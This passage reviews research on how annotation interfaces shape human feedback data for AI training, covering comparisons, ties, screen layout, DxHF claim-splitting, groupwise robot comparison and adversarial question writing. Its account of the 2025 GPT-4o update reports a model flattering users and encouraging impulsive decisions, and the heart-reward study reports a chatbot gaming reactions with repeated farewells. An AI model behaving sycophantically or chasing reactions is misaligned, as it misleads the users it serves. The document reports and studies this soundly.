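When people compared replies directly, unaided Alpaca won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people scored each reply instead, the gains were 5 points for ratings and 4.3 for comparisons. The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. With only 553 test questions, however, a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that scoring favours the model trained on ratings. It does suggest that a developer who tested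 only by comparison would see the comparison-trained model lead by almost six points, a gap that nearly disappears under scoring.

### Should there be a tie button?

Instructions for annotators usually rule out ties, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). Wang and colleagues left out a tie button to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. Annotators could decline to choose only by declaring both replies invalid. Because annotators disagreed, 22% of the pairs had an average preference of zero, and the researchers excluded those pairs from training. Some of them were probably ties on which annotators disagreed because they had to pick one reply.

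Suppose 50% of annotators prefer reply A, 20% prefer B and 30% see no difference. If they have a tie button and the developer discards the ties, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of ln(50/20), or 0.92. If they have to choose and the undecided split evenly, A wins by 65 to 35 and its lead shrinks to 0.62. If the undecided all pick B because it is longer, the lead disappears. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that when people see some replies as tied, forced choices distort the strength of preference a reward model learns.

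A tie can also mean either that two models are equally good or that the question was too easy to separate them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. For a typical pair of models, 11.4% of votes were ties, rising to 21.1% when the models were closely matched, as one would expect if people press "tie" when two models are equally good. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), which studied three datasets in which 30–40% of comparisons were ties, found that ties were about 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Two models that both name the capital of France correctly may differ greatly on harder questions. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings made predictions of later comparisons 1–3% more accurate.

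More buttons can separate some of these meanings. Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose A, B, "Tie" for equally good replies, or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option avoids recording two useless replies as a success, but it doesn't show whether the replies were bad or the annotator couldn't judge them. A developer would want to fix the model if the replies were bad, but find a better-informed annotator if the current one couldn't judge.

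### One screen or several

Even a yes-or-no label depends on the design of the screen used to collect it. Kern and colleagues asked 917 annotators to judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task, all with the same definitions and 3,000 tweets. Each tweet received three annotations per version.

The researchers then trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, separately on the labels from each version and tested all the models on labels pooled from the five versions. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

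| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model score, offensive | Model score, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
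| E: all tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Annotators who used the single screen applied the fewest hate speech and offensive language labels. This design also takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common in practice. An annotator who ticks "offensive language" there can move on without giving hate speech much thought, whereas separate screens require an answer to each question.

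Label order also mattered, since annotators who went through the whole batch twice used each label more often when it came first. The researchers suggest that fatigue may explain weaker results from the second pass. They cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The corresponding gap between versions B and C is in the same direction but is only 1.4 percentage points.

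The model trained on labels from the single screen did worst on offensive language. This doesn't prove that those labels were less accurate, because the experiment had no independent answer key and four-fifths of the test labels came from the other screens. For hate speech, all the models did best when tested on labels from the single screen. The experiment therefore can't show which design is best, but it does show that the design affects which tweets a model flags. On offensive language, the four models trained on labels from separate questions agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90) and less with the single-screen model (0.68 to 0.75).

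An annotator's answer can also depend partly on the previous item. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, found this effect in a study of three datasets. After using a label once, a person may become more or less likely to use it again, and a poor item can raise or lower the score of the next one. Shuffling the order for each annotator keeps these errors from always falling on the same items.

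### Comments, sketches and edits

Comparisons limit people to what the model has already produced. If neither of two designs is good, a designer can pick the less bad one but can't show what a good one would look like. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, tested alternatives with 21 professional designers. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four ways of judging app and web page designs made by a language model:

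- choosing the better of two designs
- writing comments on one design
- sketching, which meant marking part of a design and attaching a comment
- revising the design directly in professional software

The researchers turned this feedback into pairs of designs for training. For comments and sketches, a language model changed the design as the designer had asked, and the new version counted as better than the original. For revisions, the designer's own version counted as better. To check the pairs, members of the research team chose the better design in each without knowing which one the feedback favoured.

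| Feedback | Pieces collected | Researchers agreed with the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comment | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketch | 181 | 63.6% |
| Revision | 64 | 76.1% |

Agreement on the comparisons was no better than chance. When the team trained a design model on each kind of feedback, sketches produced the best model and revisions the second best. Comments and comparisons brought no improvement or made the model slightly worse, although designers had produced almost 17 times as many comparisons as revisions.

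This is evidence against judging an interface only by how fast it collects answers, but the interfaces were not compared on equal terms. An automatic filter had removed the weakest designs before the designers saw them, so many comparisons were between similar designs. In revision pairs, a professional designer had just spent more than three minutes, on average, improving one of the two designs, so high agreement on these pairs may partly mean that they were easy to judge. The results for comments also depend on how well the language model carried them out, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In the final test, members of the research team compared each pair of trained models only about 27 times, so the order of sketches and revisions could easily be due to chance.

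Low agreement alone may not explain why the comparisons failed. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of social chatbots, three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen annotator's judgment per pair did as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs (71.0% and 70.9% accuracy on unanimous test pairs). The comparisons may have failed because a thousand comparisons of similar designs were too few for random disagreement to average out.

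Written reasons do not always help a model either. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out annotators' explanations before naming the better reply. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0%. Sketches may have worked better because each comment pointed to a specific part of the screen, which showed the language model what to change.

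### Making strong answers cost something

Another weakness of ratings is that people give up nothing by choosing the top score. In Bansal and colleagues' study, about 80% of the human scores were above the midpoint of the scale, and a large share were the maximum score of seven. Political surveys have the same problem, because many people say they "strongly" favour policies they would do little to support.

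In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to one of three ways of giving their views on ten policies. The first group said whether they favoured or opposed each policy and how strongly. The second also said how important each issue was to them. The third had 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies, and one vote on an issue cost 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

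Under this pricing, the nth vote on an issue costs 2n − 1 credits. Someone who buys votes until the next one isn't worth its price will end up with a number roughly proportional to how much they care about the issue. If every vote cost the same, they would do better to spend all their credits on the issue they care about most.

The researchers then compared the answers with behaviour, such as donating possible lottery winnings to groups for or against gun control, or writing to senators. Votes predicted donations significantly better than the ordinary scale. On four tasks given months later to a smaller sample, the relationship with behaviour was at least twice as strong for votes as for the ordinary scale. Adding the importance question strengthened the relationship by half at most, and never by a statistically significant amount. The later sample was too small to show clearly that votes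 beat the importance question.

The voting method needed a 90-second explanatory video, and 6% of the people assigned to it dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups. Giving annotators a similar budget of votes might spread out their scores for chatbot replies, but the number of votes a reply received would depend on which other replies were in the batch.

### Thumbs and hearts

Once a chatbot is in use, developers can collect reactions from users at almost no cost. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and treated every reply without one as a negative example, although most users who leave no heart have expressed no opinion.

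Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users left hearts. The researchers then trained new versions to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe. A small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became bubblier. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and with too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. A more accurate reward model would not have solved these problems, since this one had correctly learned what earns a heart.

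OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The thumbs data probably contributed, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account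 does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

The tests before release had a related weakness because they partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs clicks. Those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and trusted the favourable numbers.

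OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It did not promise to drop the thumbs data, which it said was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That may be difficult, since Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, are much harder to model than heart reactions.

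## Can a better screen layout help people compare outputs?

On the standard screen for collecting preferences, the annotator sees a conversation and two replies, and picks the better reply. Anthropic used a screen like this for the dataset behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). This layout is still common. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where users compare two anonymous chatbots side by side, and participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also saw replies side by side.

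The screen looks simple because it leaves most of the work to the annotator. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks that work into steps. The annotator has to understand the conversation, read both replies, find the parts that deal with the same point, decide which reply handles each point better, and combine these judgements into one choice. If two replies about a wine stain both recommend salt, one in its first sentence and the other in its last, the annotator has to remember the first mention or look back for it.

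### What people read before they choose

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked 300 people as they judged 1,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. The screen blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what each person read and for how long.

Annotators reread part of the text in 54% of comparisons. They returned to the reply they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%. They often skipped the ends of replies, especially the rejected one. Many people therefore seem to make up their minds partway through and then check their choice, instead of comparing the replies point by point.

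Skipping text may do little harm, since annotators who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words (58%) as those who disagreed (57%). Annotators who disagreed went back and forth between the two replies more often, perhaps because those replies were harder to compare. The blurring may have changed how people read, because they could not glance at the other reply.

### Keeping the texts in view

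Keeping the texts on screen while people answer questions about them is an easy improvement. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched people rate a workplace chatbot's answers. In a version that showed one text at a time and listed each question separately, all five participants complained that they had to scroll between the text and the questions. Clicking the information icon beside a criterion sent them to the top of the page instead of showing its definition.

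The researchers then pinned the source text and the chatbot's answer side by side at the top of the window, put all the questions in one grid and added an introductory page. None of the five new participants complained about difficulty seeing the texts. They chose the middle rating 33 times, compared with 59 times in the first group, and agreement rose slightly, from 0.965 to 0.975. They also took 16 minutes longer on average, mostly because they wrote longer explanations. The study can't show that the layout improved the ratings, because it had so few participants and the labels on the rating scale also changed.

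### Splitting replies into claims

DxHF takes over part of the comparison itself. Shi and colleagues built it on the idea, which they trace to a 1975 study by Armstrong and colleagues, that people often judge more accurately when they break a problem into parts. The software prepares each pair of replies in three steps:

1. GPT-4o splits every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. A sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them.
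2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey.
3. The software links claims with similar meanings across the two replies and labels each link with a keyword.

Pointing at a claim highlights its counterpart in the other reply. The claims stay in their original order unless the annotator sorts them by relevance. Annotators can still read the full replies, and can show or hide the list of claims with a button. They finish by choosing one reply, so developers can use the result like any other pairwise comparison.

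Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated annotators. GPT-4o scored either whole replies or single claims for helpfulness. The simulated annotator preferred reply A to reply B with probability logistic(β(s(A) − s(B))), where s is a reply's score and a higher β makes choices less random. Every version that split replies beat whole replies when β was below 2.

Part of this advantage may come from adding scores instead of averaging them. The researchers describe the score of a split reply as the average of its claims' scores, but their formula adds them. If the simulation used the sum, a lead of 0.1 per claim would become a lead of 1 over ten claims. At β = 1, the chance of choosing the better reply would then rise from 52% to 73% without any improvement in judgement.

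### The test with 160 people

Shi and colleagues then asked 160 people to make five comparisons on a standard screen and five with DxHF. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the choice recorded in Anthropic's dataset. Accuracy was 61.6% on the standard screen and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.03). Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

DxHF's accuracy gain of 4.7 percentage points may justify the extra 18 seconds. If three annotators each had 61.6% accuracy on the standard screen and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 67% of the time. DxHF achieved nearly the same accuracy with one annotator. But people who read the same misleading reply often make the same mistake, so extra annotators would probably help less than this calculation suggests.

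The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain of their answers. If everyone counted equally in the overall average, the other 22 participants must have done about six points worse with DxHF. The loss could be chance in so small a group, but some participants said the extra information distracted them in simple comparisons. Participants rated their certainty after using each screen, so DxHF may have influenced who counted as uncertain.

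The study used only ten conversations. Its significance test accounts for differences between participants but not between conversations, and a 47-point improvement on a single conversation could produce the whole gain. The researchers also excluded short replies, questions that required specialist knowledge, and pairs of replies whose lengths differed by more than 30 words. The results therefore don't show whether DxHF makes people more or less likely to favour long replies. It could increase that preference, since a longer reply usually produces a longer list of claims.

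The answers counted as right are also doubtful, because they came from earlier annotators who used the standard screen. According to de Langis and colleagues, only one annotator had judged each pair. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time, and the annotators in the mouse-tracking study matched the recorded choices 59% of the time.

Errors in the answer key, which records the original annotators' choices, could make DxHF look worse or better than it is. If 75% of those choices were right and the errors were random, the measured scores would imply that true accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. But the annotators may have shared a bias, such as a preference for replies with many relevant details. If DxHF draws attention to the same details, people will match the annotators' choices more often without judging any better.

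### Which features help, and which could mislead

In a smaller study, 36 participants used the full version of DxHF, a version without links and a version without fading. They rated the full version most useful (4.31 out of 5, against 3.94 without links and 3.81 without fading), and the differences were statistically significant.

Of the 108 answers given with each version, 72 were correct with the full version (66.7%), 71 without links (65.7%) and 68 without fading (63.0%). Differences this small are weak evidence about which feature helps. Every version split the replies into claims, so the study doesn't show the effect of splitting by itself.

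Fading may lead annotators to overlook something that should affect their choice. In one pair from the mouse-tracking study, a user asked how to flavour beef patties, and an annotator lingered on one reply's odd remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. DxHF might fade that remark because it has little to do with beef. Splitting a reply into claims could also make it seem to contain more points than it does. One example in the researchers' instructions to GPT-4o turns a single point, that drivers must have their own ideas about what to do, into two nearly identical claims.

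Other studies suggest that such guidance can backfire. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) found that its 1,337 annotators generally worked faster with good highlights, but that bad highlights could make them less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant's labels and explanations, while search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

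Shi and colleagues tried to limit the risk by keeping faded claims legible and the original text available. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, had a stricter rule. Annotators had to record their own judgement before seeing an analysis, and could revise that judgement afterwards. The same rule would suit DxHF, and would also let researchers measure how often the claims change people's minds.

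DxHF is meant for comparing replies on their facts or on how well they perform a task. Shi and colleagues say it is poorly suited to judging the coherence, tone or style of a whole text. A reply can be condescending even if each of its claims is true and relevant. One participant also warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the whole reply.

### Comparing groups of robot movements

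Short videos of robots are easier to take in at a glance than long texts, so annotators can compare many at once. Teaching a simulated robot to walk forward can take more than 700 pairwise comparisons. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) designed a screen that turns each choice into several training pairs.

The left side of the screen is a circular map of the robot's recent behaviour. The software groups clips by how similar their movements are, allowing for differences in speed, and places these groups within larger ones. Each segment of the innermost ring stands for one clip, and the segments further out stand for groups. Coloured lines show which comparisons the user has already made. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons between the clips that three reward models disagree about most. The map doesn't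 show the models' predicted rewards, so that users rely on their own preferences.

The user selects two groups, watches their clips on the right side of the screen, removes or moves any that don't belong, and chooses the group that comes closer to the desired behaviour. If a group of eight beats a group of five, the software creates eight training pairs and uses every clip at least once. Matching every clip with every clip in the other group would create 40 pairs, but when the researchers tried this, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. Some pairs may be wrong even if the user chose the right group, because the best clip in the losing group can be better than the worst clip in the winning one.

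Kompatscher and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with simulated users, running training five times per task. Rewards in the table are scaled so that the middle half of the results spans one unit.

| What the simulated user compared | Average number of pairs | Reward gain over single clips | Reward when all methods had equal numbers of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single clips | 400 | – | 0.58 |
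| Groups suggested by the software | 1,209 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Groups the user found | 690 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The researchers describe the gain of 0.69 as a 69.34% improvement, but their percentages appear to be differences on this scale, not relative increases. The reported gains for the two steps down the table, 41.3% and 28.04%, add up to exactly 69.34%, whereas relative increases would compound.

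With equal numbers of pairs, groups suggested by the software did significantly worse than single clips. Groups the user found did better than single clips, but not significantly (p = 0.08). Pairs taken from groups therefore seem to be individually less useful, and the method's success depends on finding good groups. The simulated user had an advantage because it used the true rewards to pick groups that covered the whole range from bad to good behaviour, whereas a real user has to find them by watching clips.

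Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning then spent 21 minutes with each screen, giving feedback to train a one-legged robot to hop forward. Groupwise comparison produced 86.7% more pairs on average, with an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for the other screen. The lower error rate may partly reflect easier comparisons, since participants found about a third of them themselves and could remove awkward clips.

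The trained robots earned an average reward of 1,043 with groupwise comparison and 648 with pairwise comparison. Groupwise comparison produced the better robot in seven of the ten cases. If each method were equally likely to win each case, groupwise comparison would still win seven or more about 17% of the time, and Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. A news item from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, reports a 60% improvement, but its opening lines omit this caveat.

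Participants found the new screen more efficient and useful but harder to use. A careless choice also does more damage because it can create several wrong pairs at once. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that their map would scale to language models. Long texts are also a problem because nobody can take in eight of them at a glance.

### One scheme for both designs

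Danqing Shi, who worked on both tools, later described them in a common scheme. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, divides an interface into five stages and applies them to six existing designs, including these three:

| Stage | Standard screen | DxHF | Groupwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling outputs | Two replies | Two replies | Random clips of current behaviour |
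| Transforming them | No change | Claims, shading and links | A map of similar clips |
| Displaying them | Texts side by side | Claims that open and close | Groups that open as videos |
| Analysis by the user | Reading | Highlighting and sorting claims | Exploring and editing groups |
| Feedback | Preferred reply | Preferred reply | Preferred group, turned into pairs |

The scheme helps show which stages each tool changes. DxHF keeps the first and last stages the same, so a developer can add it to an existing project without changing the training method. Groupwise comparison samples the robot's behaviour in the same way as pairwise comparison but changes the other four stages, so if the robot improves, it is harder to tell which change was responsible. Shi's paper is a workshop proposal without an experiment, so it doesn't establish which stage matters most.

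Independent replications of either tool are hard to find. The DxHF study collected people's choices but did not train a language model on them. It therefore doesn't show whether DxHF corrects biases that annotators share or only prevents random mistakes, which collecting more answers on the standard screen could also cancel out.

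## What happens when people see the model's prediction and its reasons?

DxHF shows annotators an analysis of two replies, but not how the model being trained would rate them. Some other interfaces include interpretation cues, which can show a model's prediction, its confidence, or the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction. For example, when someone labels an email for a spam filter, the screen could show the filter's prediction ("spam"), its confidence (85%) and the words that contributed most, such as "winner" and "claim".

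These cues reveal different mistakes. The guess shows whether the filter is wrong about this email. High confidence in a wrong guess suggests the filter will make the same mistake on similar emails. Highlighted words can show that a correct guess was made for a bad reason. For example, a filter that correctly labels an email as spam because it begins with "Dear" will probably mislabel ordinary letters.

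### How software decides which words to highlight

The obvious way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and see how much the probability of the model's prediction drops. For a 100-word question, this takes 100 extra runs of the model every time someone edits the text. A common shortcut estimates all 100 drops from one calculation.

Neural language models represent each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Call the vector for word i vᵢ, and let f be the probability that the model gives to its prediction. Deleting the word is roughly like setting every number in vᵢ to zero. The gradient ∂f/∂vᵢ gives the rate at which f changes as each of those numbers changes. If these rates stayed the same all the way to zero, the fall in f would be

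importance of word i = ∂f/∂vᵢ · vᵢ,

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Real models use hundreds of numbers per word, but two are enough for an example. If vᵢ is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.10, 0.05), the importance is 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.15. The software would then estimate that deleting the word lowers the probability by 15 percentage points, and would highlight it more strongly than a word that scores 0.02.

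The rates do change in practice, so the highlights are approximate. They can also mislead when a text contains two clues and either alone would support the prediction. Deleting one clue hardly affects the prediction because the other remains, so both may look unimportant. Deleting words one at a time, without the shortcut, has the same weakness.

### Quiz writers against a machine

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) gave interpretation cues to people writing questions to make a model fail. The writers came from the community around Quizbowl, a competition between schools or universities. Each Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues, with the hardest first. A moderator reads it aloud, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

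As writers typed a question in one part of the screen, a second part showed the model's five best guesses, and a third highlighted the words that had contributed most to the prediction. If the top guess was correct, the second part also showed where in the question the model first got it right. The aim was to write a question that people could answer but that the model would get wrong, or at least get right only near the end.

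Wallace and colleagues describe someone writing a question about Johannes Brahms. The first draft says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed the composer some pieces, and the model immediately answers "Brahms". The writer sees that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so they call him the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein instead, and the model predicts Chopin. A later sentence mentions "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", which leads the model back to Brahms, so the writer puts the title in German and the model fails. Someone who knows Brahms's music could still answer both versions.

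The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against a search system that matched clues with earlier questions and 406 against a neural network. Writers could submit a question even if the model answered it correctly.

The first-round questions, all written to be hard for the search system, were also hard for models that the writers had never seen. Given the full text of each question, one of these models, a neural network, answered 54.1% of ordinary test questions correctly but only 32.4% of the new ones.

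People did not find the new questions harder. Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 questions from a national high school championship. The players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also answered the new questions sooner, with 41.6% of the text still unread, against 28.3% for the standard ones (p = 0.0047). In a live match on the new questions, a human team beat the leading Quizbowl system by 300 points to 30. The same system had beaten a comparable team by 475 to 200 on ordinary questions.

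### Did the highlights help?

The writers' edits suggest that the highlights helped at least sometimes. Wallace and colleagues recorded every change and found that rewriting the highlighted words often fooled the model. One writer replaced the highlighted word "molecules" with "species", and the neural network no longer gave the right answer. Another fooled the search system by replacing a phrase containing the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" with one the system associated with a wrong answer, "sphere".

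The highlights did not always help writers. In one session, a writer repeatedly rewrote the highlighted parts of a question, failed to fool the neural network and eventually gave up. This was possibly because the question contained more than one clue that was enough to answer it, so the network could use another each time the writer removed one. The search system's highlights were more direct because they marked words that matched its index.

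Writers at the live events told the researchers that the most useful feature was finding out which clues were overused. One had thought that Kraków becoming a free city was an unusual clue to the Congress of Vienna, until the model recognised it at once. A writer could learn that a clue was overused from the model's guesses alone, without any highlighted words.

Wallace and colleagues don't describe a comparison group of writers who worked without the cues. Their experiment therefore shows that skilled writers using this screen can produce questions that are hard for models and easy for people, but it doesn't show how much the cues helped. The writers were experts who had an opponent to beat and competed for prizes. Some might have written equally difficult questions if they had only been told to avoid famous clues.

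What writers learned from the cues also depended on which model produced them. Questions written against the search system also fooled the neural networks, but those written against the neural network had little effect on the search system. Writers had confused the network by adding irrelevant details, such as a clue about "the history of shaving" in a question about Tiananmen Square. The search system largely ignored these details. Feedback that exposes one model's quirks may therefore do little to improve another.

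### Does having a model to beat produce better training data?

Two later studies did include a comparison group. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, asked annotators to read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, write five questions about it and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each annotator either to write ordinary questions or to try to fool one of two models, which answered each question immediately. Of the 984 participants, 741 wrote questions and the others checked them.

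The researchers then trained new models on equally large sets of questions from each group. Two sets came from the annotators who had tried to fool the language model BERT. One contained only questions that had fooled it, and the other was a random selection from all the questions those annotators had written about the same articles. The table shows how often RoBERTa, another language model, which no annotator had tried to fool, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions.

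| Training questions | Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | DROP (often needs arithmetic) | BioASQ (biomedical) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9% | 34.1% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Random selection from annotators trying to fool BERT | 21.3% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary questions | 12.8% | 24.4% | 41.3% | 47.0% |

Models trained on questions written to fool a model did better on other tests built to fool models, including DROP, but worse on most other tests. BERT itself did significantly better on 9 of 12 existing datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions written to fool it.

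Seeing the model's answers changed what annotators asked about. In a sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 in a sample of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that annotators noticed BERT was good at dates and names and stopped asking about them. Annotators had an incentive to do this because they earned 75 cents for five questions plus a 15-cent bonus for each one that fooled the model. The resulting data captured BERT's weaknesses well but was less representative of ordinary questions.

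The random selection did better than the fooling questions on the table's three ordinary and arithmetic tests, and about equally well on the first test. One reason may be that a model also appears to fail when the annotator has marked the wrong answer. Suppose 5% of questions are marked with a wrong answer and the model "fails" all of them. If it fails 27% of questions overall, roughly BERT's rate in this study, the faulty questions make up 5/27, or 19%, of those that fooled it. Keeping only the apparent failures would then almost quadruple the share of bad data. The researchers had other annotators check about a fifth of the questions and discarded the work of careless writers, but some errors probably remained.

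### Suggested questions

Kaushik and colleagues proposed giving annotators a question to edit instead of a blank box. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea with questions written by a language model. Annotators could accept a suggestion, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 questions for each version. Three other annotators checked each question.

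Some versions offered suggestions to which the writing model assigned a high probability. Others offered questions that a second, question-answering model had answered incorrectly or with low confidence. In some versions, annotators also received a bonus for writing questions that the second model answered incorrectly. The table shows six of the 20 versions. The last two columns give the score of a model trained on the resulting questions, measured by the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

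| What annotators did | Median seconds per question | Questions that beat the model | Score on hard adversarial questions | Score on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote ordinary questions alone | 57.2 | 0.63% | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Tried to beat the model alone | 61.5 | 1.86% | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Wrote ordinary questions with likely suggestions | 37.5 | 0.62% | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Wrote ordinary questions with suggestions the model had failed | 55.6 | 4.02% | 20.0 | 54.3 |
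| Tried to beat the model with likely suggestions, including answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Tried to beat the model with suggestions it had failed, including answers | 56.3 | 9.53% | 29.3 | 55.5 |

Without suggestions, trying to beat the model raised the score on other datasets by 6.8 points, the opposite of what Kaushik and colleagues usually found. Bartolo and colleagues note that adversarial questions tend to help more in small datasets, and theirs had 2,000 questions, while Kaushik and colleagues had more than 11,000. Bartolo and colleagues also checked every question and kept those that failed to beat the model as well as those that succeeded. The two studies also used different articles and different models to beat, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

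The gain can hardly come from the questions that beat the model, because only about 37 of the 2,000 did. Annotators must have written different questions when they were trying to beat it, even though they nearly always failed. Kaushik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when their random selection did better than the questions that had fooled BERT. But both studies paid a bonus only to annotators who were competing against a model, so they can't separate the effect of seeing the model's answer from the effect of the money. Neither study describes showing annotators highlighted words.

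Suggestions helped annotators find the model's mistakes much faster. People working without suggestions needed about 81 minutes for each valid question that beat the model, while the fastest version with suggestions took 11. But finding more mistakes did not reliably mean the data was more helpful. Annotators who edited questions the model had answered wrong beat it more than twice as often as people trying to beat it without suggestions (4.02% and 1.86%), yet their data produced a worse model on both measures in the table.

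Suggestions may also have made the data narrower. Fifteen of the 20 versions combined suggestions with an opponent. On other datasets, all 15 scored below the version with an opponent and no suggestions, by 2.7 points on average. Chance could explain this, since the version without suggestions would come first one time in 16 even if all 16 were equally good. But the pattern of gains also points towards imitation. The largest gains on adversarial questions came from suggestions by a model trained on earlier adversarial questions, and Bartolo and colleagues found that data was generally most useful on tests resembling the suggestion model's training data.

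### When a robot asks for help

When a robot asks a person for help, including its prediction can make the question clearer. The person isn't looking for the robot's mistakes and may not know why it is asking. If a robot in a corridor asks "Where are we?", a passer-by might name the building, the floor or the nearest room. If it says "I think we are outside room 312. Is that right?", the passer-by can tell what kind of answer it needs.

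Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, found that giving people context and a prediction helped them label data, while a statement of uncertainty did not. In the first study, people labelled their own activities for a program that was learning to recognise those activities. In the second, people sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged whether strangers could be interrupted at work. The researchers could check the second group's labels against the strangers' own reports, which are a better standard than another annotator's opinion, at least for questions about the strangers' own email and work.

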